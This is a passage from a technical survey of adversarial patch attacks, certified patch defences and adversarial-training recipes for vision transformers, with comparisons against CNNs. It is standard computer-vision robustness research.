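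Lovisotto and colleagues offer a reason why such an attention term adds little. The gradient of an attention head has two parts, one through the attention weights and one through the values. In trained ViTs and DeiTs, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, because softmax often operates where it is almost flat. Gradient attacks therefore work mainly through the values, as if the weights were nearly constant. Patch-Fool's attention term has the same problem because it uses the weights after softmax.

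Their own attack, Attention-Fool, uses the scores before softmax. For head $h$ in layer $l$, it raises the average score that the $n$ queries give to the attacker's key $i^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}_{kq}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}B^{hl}_{j i^*},\qquad B^{hl}=\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The attack combines the heads and layers with a smooth maximum, so it can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to redirect. A variant raises only the score given by the class token. Lovisotto and colleagues added these terms to the cross-entropy loss and ran 250 steps of PGD on 1,000 images, with one 16 × 16 patch in the top-left corner. Models marked 384 take 384 × 384 images, and the patch covers 0.17% of each.

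| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with momentum | With the better attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 39.8% |

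Every transformer ended with lower accuracy than ResNet50, but momentum, which smooths the direction of successive steps, usually lowered accuracy more than the attention terms did. The models were not matched for size, as ViT-B and DeiT-B are more than three times as large as ResNet50. A random search without gradients also left ResNet50 ahead at the standard resolution, with 70.8% accuracy against 57.3% for DeiT-B and 49.8% for ViT-B, so the ranking does not depend on gradient-based attacks working better against one family.

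The clearest evidence that an attack can succeed by targeting attention alone comes from DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer behind a ResNet. Lovisotto and colleagues optimized a patch only to raise the attention scores in DETR's first transformer layer, ignoring the detector's output. A 64 × 64 patch covering less than 0.64% of the image reduced the mean average precision of DETR with a ResNet101 from 54.4 to 2.1. Optimizing the patch with the cross-entropy loss alone reduced it only to 31.8.

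### Small changes inside the patch

Patch attacks do not always harm ViTs more than convolutional networks. Fu and colleagues also limited either how far each value in the patch could change or how many pixels could change. All rows show robust accuracy.

| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| one patch, up to 8/255 per value | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| one patch, up to 32/255 per value | 45.8% | 35.2% |
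| one patch, up to 128/255 per value | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| one patch, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.05% of the image's pixels, within one patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.5% of the image's pixels, within one patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of the image's pixels, anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |

DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50 when the change was weak or sparse, and worse when it was strong and filled most of one square. The attacks in the last two rows change the same number of pixels, about as many as one square contains. They hurt DeiT-S more than ResNet-50 when the pixels are concentrated in one square, and less when they are spread over the image.

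DeiT's advantage against weak changes may not hold when both models are trained the same way. Fu and colleagues found DeiT-Ti more robust than ResNet-18 when pixel changes within the patch were limited to 8/255 (57.6% against 45.3% robust accuracy). With a limit of about 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-Ti more often than ResNet-18 (11.2% against 2.9%). The published DeiT models were trained with heavy augmentation that the published ResNets lacked, which may explain the difference. The attacks also differed in strength, because only Fu and colleagues' Patch-Fool chose the most promising patch position.

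### Alignment with the token grid

A patch that fills exactly one square gives the attacker full control of one token, while a shifted patch covers only parts of two or four squares and gives full control of none. If the early results depended on aligning the patch with the grid of squares, they would overstate the danger from a patch placed at an arbitrary position.

Moving a finished patch is a different test from optimizing one for an unaligned position. When Gu and colleagues moved finished patches by one pixel, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to about 0.3%. Moving them 16 pixels, onto the next square, gave about 8%. Finished patches for ResNet50 also failed after a one-pixel shift, with a fooling rate of 0.06%, although *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, a 2023 paper, treats this need for alignment as a contrast with CNNs.

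An attacker who knows where the patch will be can optimize it for that position. Gu and colleagues placed patches at random, optimized them, and measured a fooling rate of 47.9% on DeiT-small, compared with 61.5% for aligned patches and 30.6% on ResNet50. Alignment therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the 31-point gap between DeiT-small and ResNet50.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, questioned whether alignment helps the attacker. They compared the 196 aligned positions with the 169 positions centred where four squares meet, where a patch covers a quarter of each of four tokens. Their attack briefly optimized a patch at every position, kept the most promising fifth of the positions, and optimized those patches for another 480 steps. It had no attention term and used a margin loss, which compares the score of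 the correct class with the highest score among the wrong classes.

They conclude that covering several tokens is preferable against networks that divide images into tokens, but their results support this only weakly. DeiT-S scored 0% with either placement, although aligned patches reached much higher losses on it. Only XCiT-S scored lower with unaligned patches, at 4.9% compared with 6.7% for aligned ones, a difference of 18 images in 1,000. XCiT-S is an unusual transformer because it has convolutions and computes attention between feature channels instead of between tokens.

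The search over positions made a larger difference than alignment. Against the more damaging of the two placements for each image, ResNet-50 kept 1.2% accuracy, far below the 24.0% that Fu and colleagues had reported. XCiT-S did best, with 4.1%. Gu and colleagues' maps of fooling rates help explain the drop. Patches near the centre of the image fool a ResNet much more often than patches near the edge, even when the object is in a corner, whereas all positions work about equally well on a DeiT. Averaging over positions, or fixing the patch in a corner, therefore makes the ResNet look more robust than it is against an attacker who can choose the position. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a central patch could hurt a CNN more than their corner patch did.

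Croce and Hein also attacked DeiT-B with a patch in that corner and lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 0%. A better loss and optimizer lowered accuracy more than the attention term had, which makes it harder to credit the success of these attacks to attention-specific objectives.

With ordinary training, then, the advantage of CNNs depends heavily on limits on where the patch can go. Croce and Hein ran the same attack on networks adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations of 4/255, and both transformers did better than ResNet-50. DeiT-S kept 21.4%, XCiT-S 18.7% and ResNet-50 14.5%, though another CNN, ConvNeXt-T, did as well as DeiT-S with 21.9%.

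### Limiting the influence of one token

If the danger is that one token takes nearly all the attention weight, flattening the weights should help. Gu and colleagues divided every attention score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax. In the example above, $T=2$ cuts the token's score advantage from 8 to 4 and its share of the weight from 94% to 22%. This made DeiT and LeViT harder to fool with little loss of clean accuracy, but it had little effect on Swin, whose windows already limit which tokens one token can affect.

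Flattening makes an attack harder but does not cap the attention a token can draw. An attacker who can raise the score by 16 instead of 8 regains the 94% share. *STRAP-ViT*, a 2026 defence, instead separates out some of the tokens and applies random transformations to them.

### Certified defences that drop tokens

New attacks have broken several patch defences that had looked strong in tests. A certified defence avoids this by proving that no patch of a given size can change the prediction, wherever it is placed. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) builds one on an existing method, derandomized smoothing.

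The method hides all of the image except a vertical strip, 19 pixels wide on ImageNet, and asks the network for a class. It repeats this for all 224 positions of the strip and takes the class with the most votes. A patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $\Delta=m+b-1$ strips of width $b$. In the worst case, the attacker moves all of those votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

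$$n_c>\max_{c'\neq c}n_{c'}+2\Delta$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$. For a 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, $\Delta=32+19-1=50$, and the winner must lead by more than 100 votes.

The network has to recognize objects from narrow strips, which gives a ViT two advantages over a CNN. It can combine the visible parts of a strip in one layer, and it can drop every token whose square is completely hidden, whereas a CNN has to process the hidden pixels too. A 19-pixel strip touches only two or three of the 14 columns of squares, so 28 or 42 of the 196 image tokens remain. Dropping the others barely changes accuracy, because each remaining token still carries its position embedding.

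Salman and colleagues kept the smoothing settings fixed and changed only the network. Certified accuracy is the share of images with a correct and provably safe prediction. The time given is for 1,024 images.

| Network | Clean accuracy with smoothing | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
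| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |

ViT-S led ResNet-50 by 13.3 points in certified accuracy, but by only 3.8 points in accuracy without smoothing. Moving the strip ten pixels at a time cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and lowered its certified accuracy only to 36.9%, still above the 26.0% that the best earlier defence had certified for patches of this size. The certified accuracies are lower bounds for a defended system, so they do not conflict with an undefended DeiT-S scoring 0% under attack.

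ViTs have remained a common choice for such defences. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026) both build on ViTs and cite their leading results in earlier certified defences. However, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that ViTs did not always outperform ResNets in defences that guarantee to detect a patch, again at 32 × 32 pixels on ImageNet. The ViT was ahead with three of the defences (64.9% certified accuracy against 55.9%), but the ResNet was ahead with PG++ (57.8% against 45.5%) and HiCert (73.6% against 70.1%).

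### Patch attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attack results do not settle the white-box ranking. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four ViT-B/16 models that they had fine-tuned to tell images of people from other images. Their patches imitated creased fabric and covered 30 to 60% of the image, far more than a single token. The success rate was 40.0% for a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, 66.4% for one pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and nearly 100% for one pre-trained with DINO, which needs no labels. Success rates varied widely within this single architecture, but the test included no CNN classifier.

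In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ten ready-made patches to 5,000 ImageNet images and found transformers much more robust than CNNs. Accuracy dropped from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-Tiny, compared with 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50 and 78.3% to 46.5% for VGG-16. They credit global attention, but the patches had been optimized on three CNNs (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). Adversarial examples generally transfer poorly from CNNs to ViTs, so the gap may be due more to the source of the patches than to attention. An attacker with access to the ViT would optimize the patch on it directly, and under those conditions DeiT-S's accuracy fell to zero in Croce and Hein's tests.

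## How to train a transformer adversarially

A ViT needs adversarial training to withstand attacks at 4/255, but existing recipes did not carry over easily. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with its usual heavy augmentation, it reached only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5. The same kind of attack had caused no trouble for a ResNet-50 with its own recipe.

Bai and colleagues attributed the failure to over-regularization. Regularization is anything that keeps a network from memorizing its training images, and heavy augmentation and adversarial attacks both have this effect. If RandAugment distorts an image, MixUp blends it with another and an attack then alters it, the result may be too hard for a network that has barely begun to learn. They therefore gradually strengthened the augmentation over the first ten epochs, for example by increasing RandAugment's distortion setting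 from 1 to 9. DeiT-S then reached about 44% accuracy under PGD-5.

Heavy augmentation does not always cause a collapse, however. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) used it at full strength from the first epoch, and their DeiT-S scored 32.7% under AutoAttack. They suspect they avoided a collapse because they raised the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters) to its full value over ten epochs instead of five.

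### Light augmentation and large weight decay

Debenedetti and colleagues then asked whether heavy augmentation helps at all. They mainly used XCiT, a transformer that computes attention between feature channels. Its small version, XCiT-S12, has 26 million parameters and is more accurate than a ResNet-50 after ordinary training (82.0% versus 76.0%). After adversarial training with DeiT's recipe, XCiT-S12 scored 28.7% under AutoAttack, well below the 35.5% that Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU scored.

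To find better settings cheaply, they trained a version with 3 million parameters on 100 of the ImageNet classes and attacked it with APGD on cross-entropy. They tuned three settings, each on top of the last:

- Radius. Increasing the attack radius gradually over the first 20 epochs raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9%.
- Augmentation. They tried all 16 combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, which blanks out part of the image. The network scored 39.2% with none of them and 35.4% with all four.
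- Weight decay. A value of 0.5, ten times the usual one, gave 42.0%. The other six values gave between 38.7% and 40.9%.

They then applied the changes to XCiT-S12 on all of ImageNet, with a shorter radius warm-up of ten epochs. Light augmentation here means random crops, flips and colour changes.

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT's recipe | 71.7% | 28.7% |
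| + radius warm-up | 72.0% | 29.4% |
| + light augmentation | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.3% | 41.8% |

Light augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. The radius warm-up, which helped considerably on the small dataset, added only 0.7 points. In ordinary training, the light recipe lowered the accuracy of XCiT-S12 from 80.5% to 79.0%, so a recipe that works well in ordinary training may not work well in adversarial training.

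Debenedetti and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. Adversarial training already regularizes the network and takes up much of its capacity, so heavy augmentation adds difficulty without much benefit. They also found that the few-step attacks used in training were more effective against a network trained with the light recipe, so such a network learns from harder adversarial examples.

The recipe also raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%, 2.4 points more than Bai and colleagues had reached with gradual heavy augmentation. PoolFormer-M12, which uses pooling instead of attention, gained only 0.6 points. Its training collapsed with a weight decay of 0.5, so its training used the usual value. Heavy augmentation can also cause problems for models without attention. The CNN ConvNeXt-T failed completely with it but reached 44.4% with the light recipe.

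### Pre-training and gradient clipping

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained ViT-B and Swin-B against ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. They used smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten of the ImageNet classes).

When ViT-B started from random weights on CIFAR-10, it underfit the data, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. Pre-training on clean ImageNet images raised robust test accuracy by about 16 points. Pre-training on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k helped slightly less. The benefit on Imagenette may not carry over to other datasets, because a network pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned Imagenette's ten classes.

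Mo and colleagues also found that gradients exploded at the start of adversarial training. They used gradient clipping, which scales any gradient with an l2 norm above 1 down to a norm of 1. Without it, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at chance accuracy, 10%, on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. With clipping, they scored 48.3% and 47.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 64.2% and 60.2% on Imagenette. Swin-B trained successfully without clipping and gained at most one percentage point from it. Clipping had almost no effect on CNNs.

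These failures resemble the collapse of DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues reported. Clipped gradients, gradual augmentation and a slower rise in the learning rate all make early training gentler, and training has succeeded with each of them where an earlier attempt had failed.

Mo and colleagues propose two more methods for the warm-up phase. Attention Random Dropping stops gradients from flowing through randomly chosen attention blocks. Perturbation Random Masking removes the adversarial perturbation from randomly chosen patches, so the network trains on images that are only partly perturbed. They report that both improve robustness further.

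With Mo and colleagues' basic recipe, the ranking of transformers and CNNs depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Swin-Ti scored 44.0% and ResNet50 scored 49.0%, but on Imagenette, Swin-Ti scored 71.8% and ResNet50 scored 61.0%. Mo and colleagues suggest that the low resolution of CIFAR-10 puts transformers at a disadvantage. On the full ImageNet, Swin-B scored 38.6% and the somewhat smaller WideResNet-50-2 scored 38.1%. The CNNs used their own default training recipe, so these gaps reflect both architecture and training.

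### Starting from a trained standard network

Singh and colleagues tested pre-training on ImageNet itself. They first trained their networks normally on ImageNet and then adversarially on the same images, so they used no extra data. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 as they changed one part of the recipe after another. The convolutional stem replaces the ViT's patch embedding with a few small convolutions.

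| Recipe | ViT-S | ViT-S with convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| random weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 34.4% | 37.1% |
| + start from a trained standard network | 39.1% | 44.3% | 41.6% |
| + heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 44.0% | 46.5% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% |

Starting from a standard pre-trained network brought the largest gain for both ViTs, 7.3 points without the stem and 9.9 with it. Such a network is not robust, but it already recognizes clean images, which Singh and colleagues argue helps in the first stages of adversarial training. Like Mo and colleagues, they found no benefit from a larger pre-training set. A ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k scored 49.6%, compared with 50.0% for one pre-trained on ImageNet alone.

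The two studies found different effects from longer training. Mo and colleagues saw no improvement when they trained for 80 epochs instead of 40, whereas Singh and colleagues' ViT-S gained 4.8 points when trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. Mo and colleagues used light augmentation and small datasets, which make a network more likely to overfit as training continues.

A good starting point also helps at larger radii. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-S with a convolutional stem, already robust at 4/255, for another 25 epochs at 8/255, and it scored 28.2% at 8/255. Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-S, trained at 8/255 from random weights, scored 25.0%, and their XCiT-L, with more than four times as many parameters as the ViT-S, scored 28.7%.

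### Light or heavy augmentation

The networks in the two ImageNet studies had different starting points, which may explain why the studies' findings on augmentation seem to conflict. In each row below, the two runs have the same starting point, number of epochs and weight decay.

| Network | Starting point | Epochs | Light augmentation | Heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | random weights | 110 | 38.8% | 29.4% |
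| ViT-S | trained standard network | 50 | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | trained standard network | 50 | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | trained standard network | 50 | 41.6% | 46.5% |

Heavy augmentation lowered XCiT-S12's score by 9.4 points when training started from random weights. When training started from an already trained network, it made almost no difference to the two ViTs and helped ConvNeXt-T. The starting point is the best available explanation for this conflict. The trained networks had already learned with heavy augmentation, so they could recognize distorted images when the attacks began. The ConvNeXt-T results also support this explanation, since heavy augmentation from random weights failed in both studies. However, no one has tested the same transformer with both kinds of augmentation from both starting points.

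The number of epochs may matter too. Singh and colleagues conclude that ViTs need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. But they did not train a ViT for 300 epochs with light augmentation, so the gain from the longer schedule may have little to do with augmentation.

The evidence on network size has a similar gap. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a ViT-B with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs, and it reached 53.5%. Singh and colleagues, who cite this result, note that such a long schedule leaves room for a slower rise in the learning rate. A larger network may also cope better with difficult images, but there is no ViT-B trained with light augmentation to compare this one with.

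The methods grouped under "heavy augmentation" also differ in their effects on robustness. In Mo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CutMix and MixUp made a pre-trained ViT-B more robust, while RandAugment made it less robust. Adding CutMix and MixUp together raised the ViT-B's AutoAttack score from 48.3% to 49.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.2% to 67.0% on Imagenette. For Debenedetti and colleagues' smallest XCiT, which started from random weights, MixUp alone lowered the score by 0.7 points and RandAugment alone lowered it by 1.6.

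The best weight decay seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. A value of 0.5 added 3.0 points for XCiT-S12. In Singh and colleagues' recipe, the same value lowered the results of two models with convolutional stems, from 44.0% to 37.2% for ViT-S and from 47.5% to 27.5% for ConvNeXt-T. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that strong weight decay helped because they had removed heavy augmentation, which Singh and colleagues kept. Strong weight decay also pulls parameters towards zero, which can do more harm to a network that starts from useful parameters.

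For a small transformer that starts from random weights, the evidence favours light augmentation and a weight decay of about 0.5. After ordinary pre-training, heavy augmentation is safe, and the usual weight decay of 0.05 works better.

### SGD, AdamW or Lion

Mo and colleagues call SGD "necessary" for the adversarial training of ViTs, although AdamW is the usual optimizer for ViTs. They compared the two optimizers under two learning-rate schedules, one cyclic and one that lowers the rate in steps. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

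| Optimizer and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.2% | 66.8% | 45.2% | 72.4% |
| AdamW, stepwise | 46.8% | 59.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.9% | 66.6% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| SGD, stepwise | 49.1% | 67.0% | 46.9% | 74.6% |

AdamW failed only on Swin-B with the stepwise schedule. With the cyclic schedule, it scored 0.2 to 2.9 points below the best SGD result. The Imagenette scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images and an uncertainty of about two points on each score. Mo and colleagues tried only one initial learning rate and one weight decay for AdamW. Their results show that SGD works well in their setting, perhaps slightly better than AdamW, but they don't show that it is necessary.

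Bai and colleagues found the opposite. Their DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD-100 when trained with the ResNet's recipe, which uses SGD but also changes the learning-rate schedule and the augmentation. Augmentation is a less likely cause, because Debenedetti and colleagues later got better results from DeiT-S with light augmentation than Bai and colleagues did with heavy augmentation. SGD and its schedule are therefore the most likely causes, although Debenedetti and colleagues also used a larger weight decay.

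*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. They trained ViT-B/2, a transformer with 2 × 2 pixel patches, on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images. With SGD, it reached only 75.1% clean accuracy, and the paper doesn't report its robust accuracy. With Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient and so moves all parameters by equal amounts, it reached 94.4% clean accuracy and 71.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The choice of optimizer hardly affected the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10, a CNN, which was 67.3% with SGD and 67.4% with Lion.

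However, Wu, Song and colleagues did not treat the two networks equally. When Lion was unstable on the WideResNet, they halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay. For the ViT with SGD, they took the learning rate from an existing WideResNet recipe. Better tuning might have improved the SGD result, but there was a gap of almost 20 points in clean accuracy to close.

The initial weights may also explain this conflict. Mo and colleagues' transformers were pre-trained and had clipped gradients, while Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S, and apparently the ViT-B/2, started from random weights. Pre-training and clipping might make SGD work better with the uneven gradients of attention layers, but none of these studies compared SGD with AdamW from both starting points. AdamW or Lion is safer when training from random weights, and SGD is workable after pre-training if the gradients are clipped.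 Debenedetti and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both used AdamW in their ImageNet recipes, with and without pre-training.

Other settings mattered much less for ViT-B/2. Wu, Song and colleagues trained it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. The model scored 71.3% with a penalty weight of 3 and 71.0% with the value of 5 used for WideResNets. They describe the lower weight as markedly better for ViTs, but the difference is within the uncertainty of a 10,000-image test set. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, raised the score from 70.5% to about 71%.

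### Reducing the cost

Each attack step takes one pass through the network, and updating the parameters takes one more. Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 110 epochs with a one-step attack, which makes 220 passes per image. Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with a two-step attack, which makes 150, and their ConvNeXt-T was still more robust (46.5% against 44.4%). This count leaves out the ordinary training of the starting network, so the saving applies only to someone who already has that network or can download it.

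One-step attacks require the least computation, but training on them risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, applied one-step training to 19 transformers from five families on ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255. Larger models were not always more robust. CaiT-S36, for example, did worse than the much smaller CaiT-XXS24. When the researchers repeated one run three times, training was very unstable and accuracy occasionally dropped to zero.

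Debenedetti and colleagues had a similar problem with XCiT-L12, which has 104 million parameters. After one-step training, it scored 43.8% under AutoAttack, below the 45.2% of the medium-sized XCiT-M12. Two-step training raised its score to 47.6%. Ten-step PGD, a weaker test, would not have revealed the problem, because the one-step XCiT-L12 scored slightly higher than XCiT-M12 on it (52.2% against 51.5%).

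Wu, Gu and colleagues reduce the cost by dropping tokens during training, which a ViT allows because attention accepts any number of them. Leaving out small terms, the number of operations in one transformer layer is

$$12\,p\,d^2+2\,p^2d$$

where $p$ is the number of tokens and $d$ their width. The second term comes from comparing every token with every other. In ViT-Base, with 196 patch tokens of width 768, it amounts to about 0.06 billion operations, against 1.39 billion for the first term. The cost is therefore nearly proportional to the number of tokens, and dropping a third of them saves about a third of the work.

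Dropping tokens at random made training more stable but lowered the final robust accuracy. Wu, Gu and colleagues instead add up the attention that each token receives in a layer and keep the tokens with the highest totals. They reason that tokens with little influence on the output also contribute little to the gradient, so dropping them keeps the training attack strong. At test time the network uses all tokens. This method took 65% as long as ordinary one-step training, and robust accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

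They also report that transformers were consistently more robust than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 after one-step training. But all the networks used a training schedule based on those of DeiT and Swin, and Bai and colleagues had found that parts of DeiT's recipe destabilize a ResNet-50, so the comparison may understate how robust the ResNets can be.

### A theory of the training radius

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how the radius affects what attention learns. Benign overfitting means that a network fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, but still does well on new data.

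Their artificial images consist of $M$ tokens. One token contains a signal, which is either the vector $\mu_+$ or the vector $\mu_-$ depending on the class. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$. All other tokens are random noise. The network is a single attention layer followed by a fixed linear map $w_O$:

$$f(X)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\left(x_l^{\top}W_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}\right)XW_Vw_O$$

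Training adjusts only the query, key and value matrices. The model has no residual connections, normalization or separate fully connected network. The attacker may move each token by a distance of up to $\tau$.

The results depend on the signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma_p\sqrt{d})$, where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ the length of a token. They also require tokens much longer than the number of training examples $N$, a small learning rate and small initial weights. Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ranges of the radius:

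- Up to about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the length of the queries and keys, training proceeds much as it would without attacks. Attention learns to favour the signal, provided that $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ exceeds a constant.
- Between that value and a constant multiple of $\|\mu\|$, the perturbations cancel what attention would learn. All tokens keep nearly equal weight and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more data, and $M$ times as many training steps.
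- From $\|\mu\|$ upwards, every possible classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the two lower ranges, the error on attacked test images is at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

for some constant $C$. A radius of half the signal's length cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the radius grows.

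The bound cannot hold all the way up to $\|\mu\|$. The two signals are $\sqrt{2}\,\|\mu\|$ apart, so an attacker with a radius of about $0.71\,\|\mu\|$ can move either one to the midpoint. The two classes then look identical, and no classifier can do better than chance. The theorem avoids a contradiction only because it doesn't specify the constant at the top of the middle range.

Zhang and colleagues advise keeping the radius within the lowest range, where attention can still learn. This may help explain why a radius warm-up is useful, since attention could learn to find the signal before the attacks become strong. However, the theorem assumes a fixed radius, so it does not cover a warm-up. They also warn about augmentation that adds noise to images, because it increases $N$ but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. The condition depends on the square of this ratio, so halving it requires four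 times as many examples.

Their experiments support the condition on $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. On artificial data with at most 22 training examples, the boundary between high and low test accuracy followed the predicted curve, and tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with added noise gave consistent results. The basic attack radius was only 5% of the signal's length.

The advice does not give a specific number such as 4/255, because the theorem does not specify its constants and a photograph has no single signal vector whose length one could measure. The theorem also describes networks that fit their attacked training images almost perfectly, whereas Mo and colleagues' ViT-B, trained from random weights, classified only about 30% of such images correctly.

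## Which components matter: attention, position information and token mixing

A ViT differs from a ResNet in several parts. It cuts the image into patches, adds position embeddings, mixes tokens by attention, keeps one resolution throughout and classifies from a class token. To find out which of these affects robustness, researchers run ablations, in which they change one part, train the new network in the same way and attack both versions. In the closest test of attention under adversarial training, replacing it with a convolution gave the same robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255. Other parts seem to matter, but most of the evidence for them comes from standard training and very small radii.

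### When components interact

An ablation measures what a part contributes to one particular network. Let $R_0$ be the robust accuracy of the original network, $R_A$ and $R_B$ its accuracy after one change each, and $R_{AB}$ its accuracy after both. If the two changes work independently, their effects add up. Otherwise, the difference

$$I=R_{AB}-R_A-R_B+R_0$$

is not zero, and neither change has a single effect that holds for every network.

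Croce and Hein changed a ResNet-50 step by step into a ConvNeXt. They trained each version normally on ImageNet, then adversarially for 16 epochs, and tested it on 1,000 images with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks at 4/255.

| Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% |
| with a patch stem | 27.4% |
| with GELU | 29.6% |
| with a patch stem and GELU | 33.4% |

On the original ResNet-50, the patch stem alone lowered the score by 0.7 points and GELU alone raised it by 1.5. Together they raised it by 5.3, which is 4.5 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Someone who tested only the patch stem would have rejected it and missed this gain. With 1,000 images, each score is uncertain by about 1.5 points, so the separate effects could be zero, but the joint gain is probably real.

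Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. Five optional components give 32 possible networks, each needing its own training run, so researchers usually test only a few.

### Attention replaced by convolution

Singh and colleagues compared ViT-S with Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which the designers of ConvNeXt built as an intermediate between the two families. Like the ViT, it turns 16 × 16 pixel patches into tokens and passes them through identical blocks without changing the resolution, but its blocks mix the tokens by depthwise convolution instead of attention. A depthwise convolution applies a separate small filter to each channel, that is, to each of the numbers that make up a token. The two networks have similar parameter counts and computational requirements.

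Singh and colleagues trained both with the same sequence of recipes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Recipe | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| random weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 60.5%, 31.7% | 61.5%, 31.8% |
| + start from a trained standard network | 68.0%, 38.9% | 66.8%, 39.1% |
| + heavy augmentation | 64.5%, 38.5% | 65.2%, 39.2% |
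| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 69.0%, 44.2% | 69.2%, 44.0% |

The final gap of 0.2 points is about ten of the 5,000 test images, well within the 0.7-point uncertainty on each score. The first row is the most strictly controlled comparison because both networks started from random weights. In the other rows, they started from published models whose standard training may have differed.

This is stronger evidence about attention than the earlier tie between DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with GELU, because those two models differed in almost every component. A small network with a ViT's layout doesn't need attention to be as robust as a ViT at 4/255.

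Swapping between attention and depthwise convolution still changes several things at once. Attention covers the whole image, while a depthwise convolution covers only nearby tokens. Attention computes its weights from the tokens, while the convolution's weights are fixed. Attention also depends on position embeddings to tell one place from another, while the convolution has a separate weight for each relative position. One of these differences could improve robustness and another could reduce it by the same amount.

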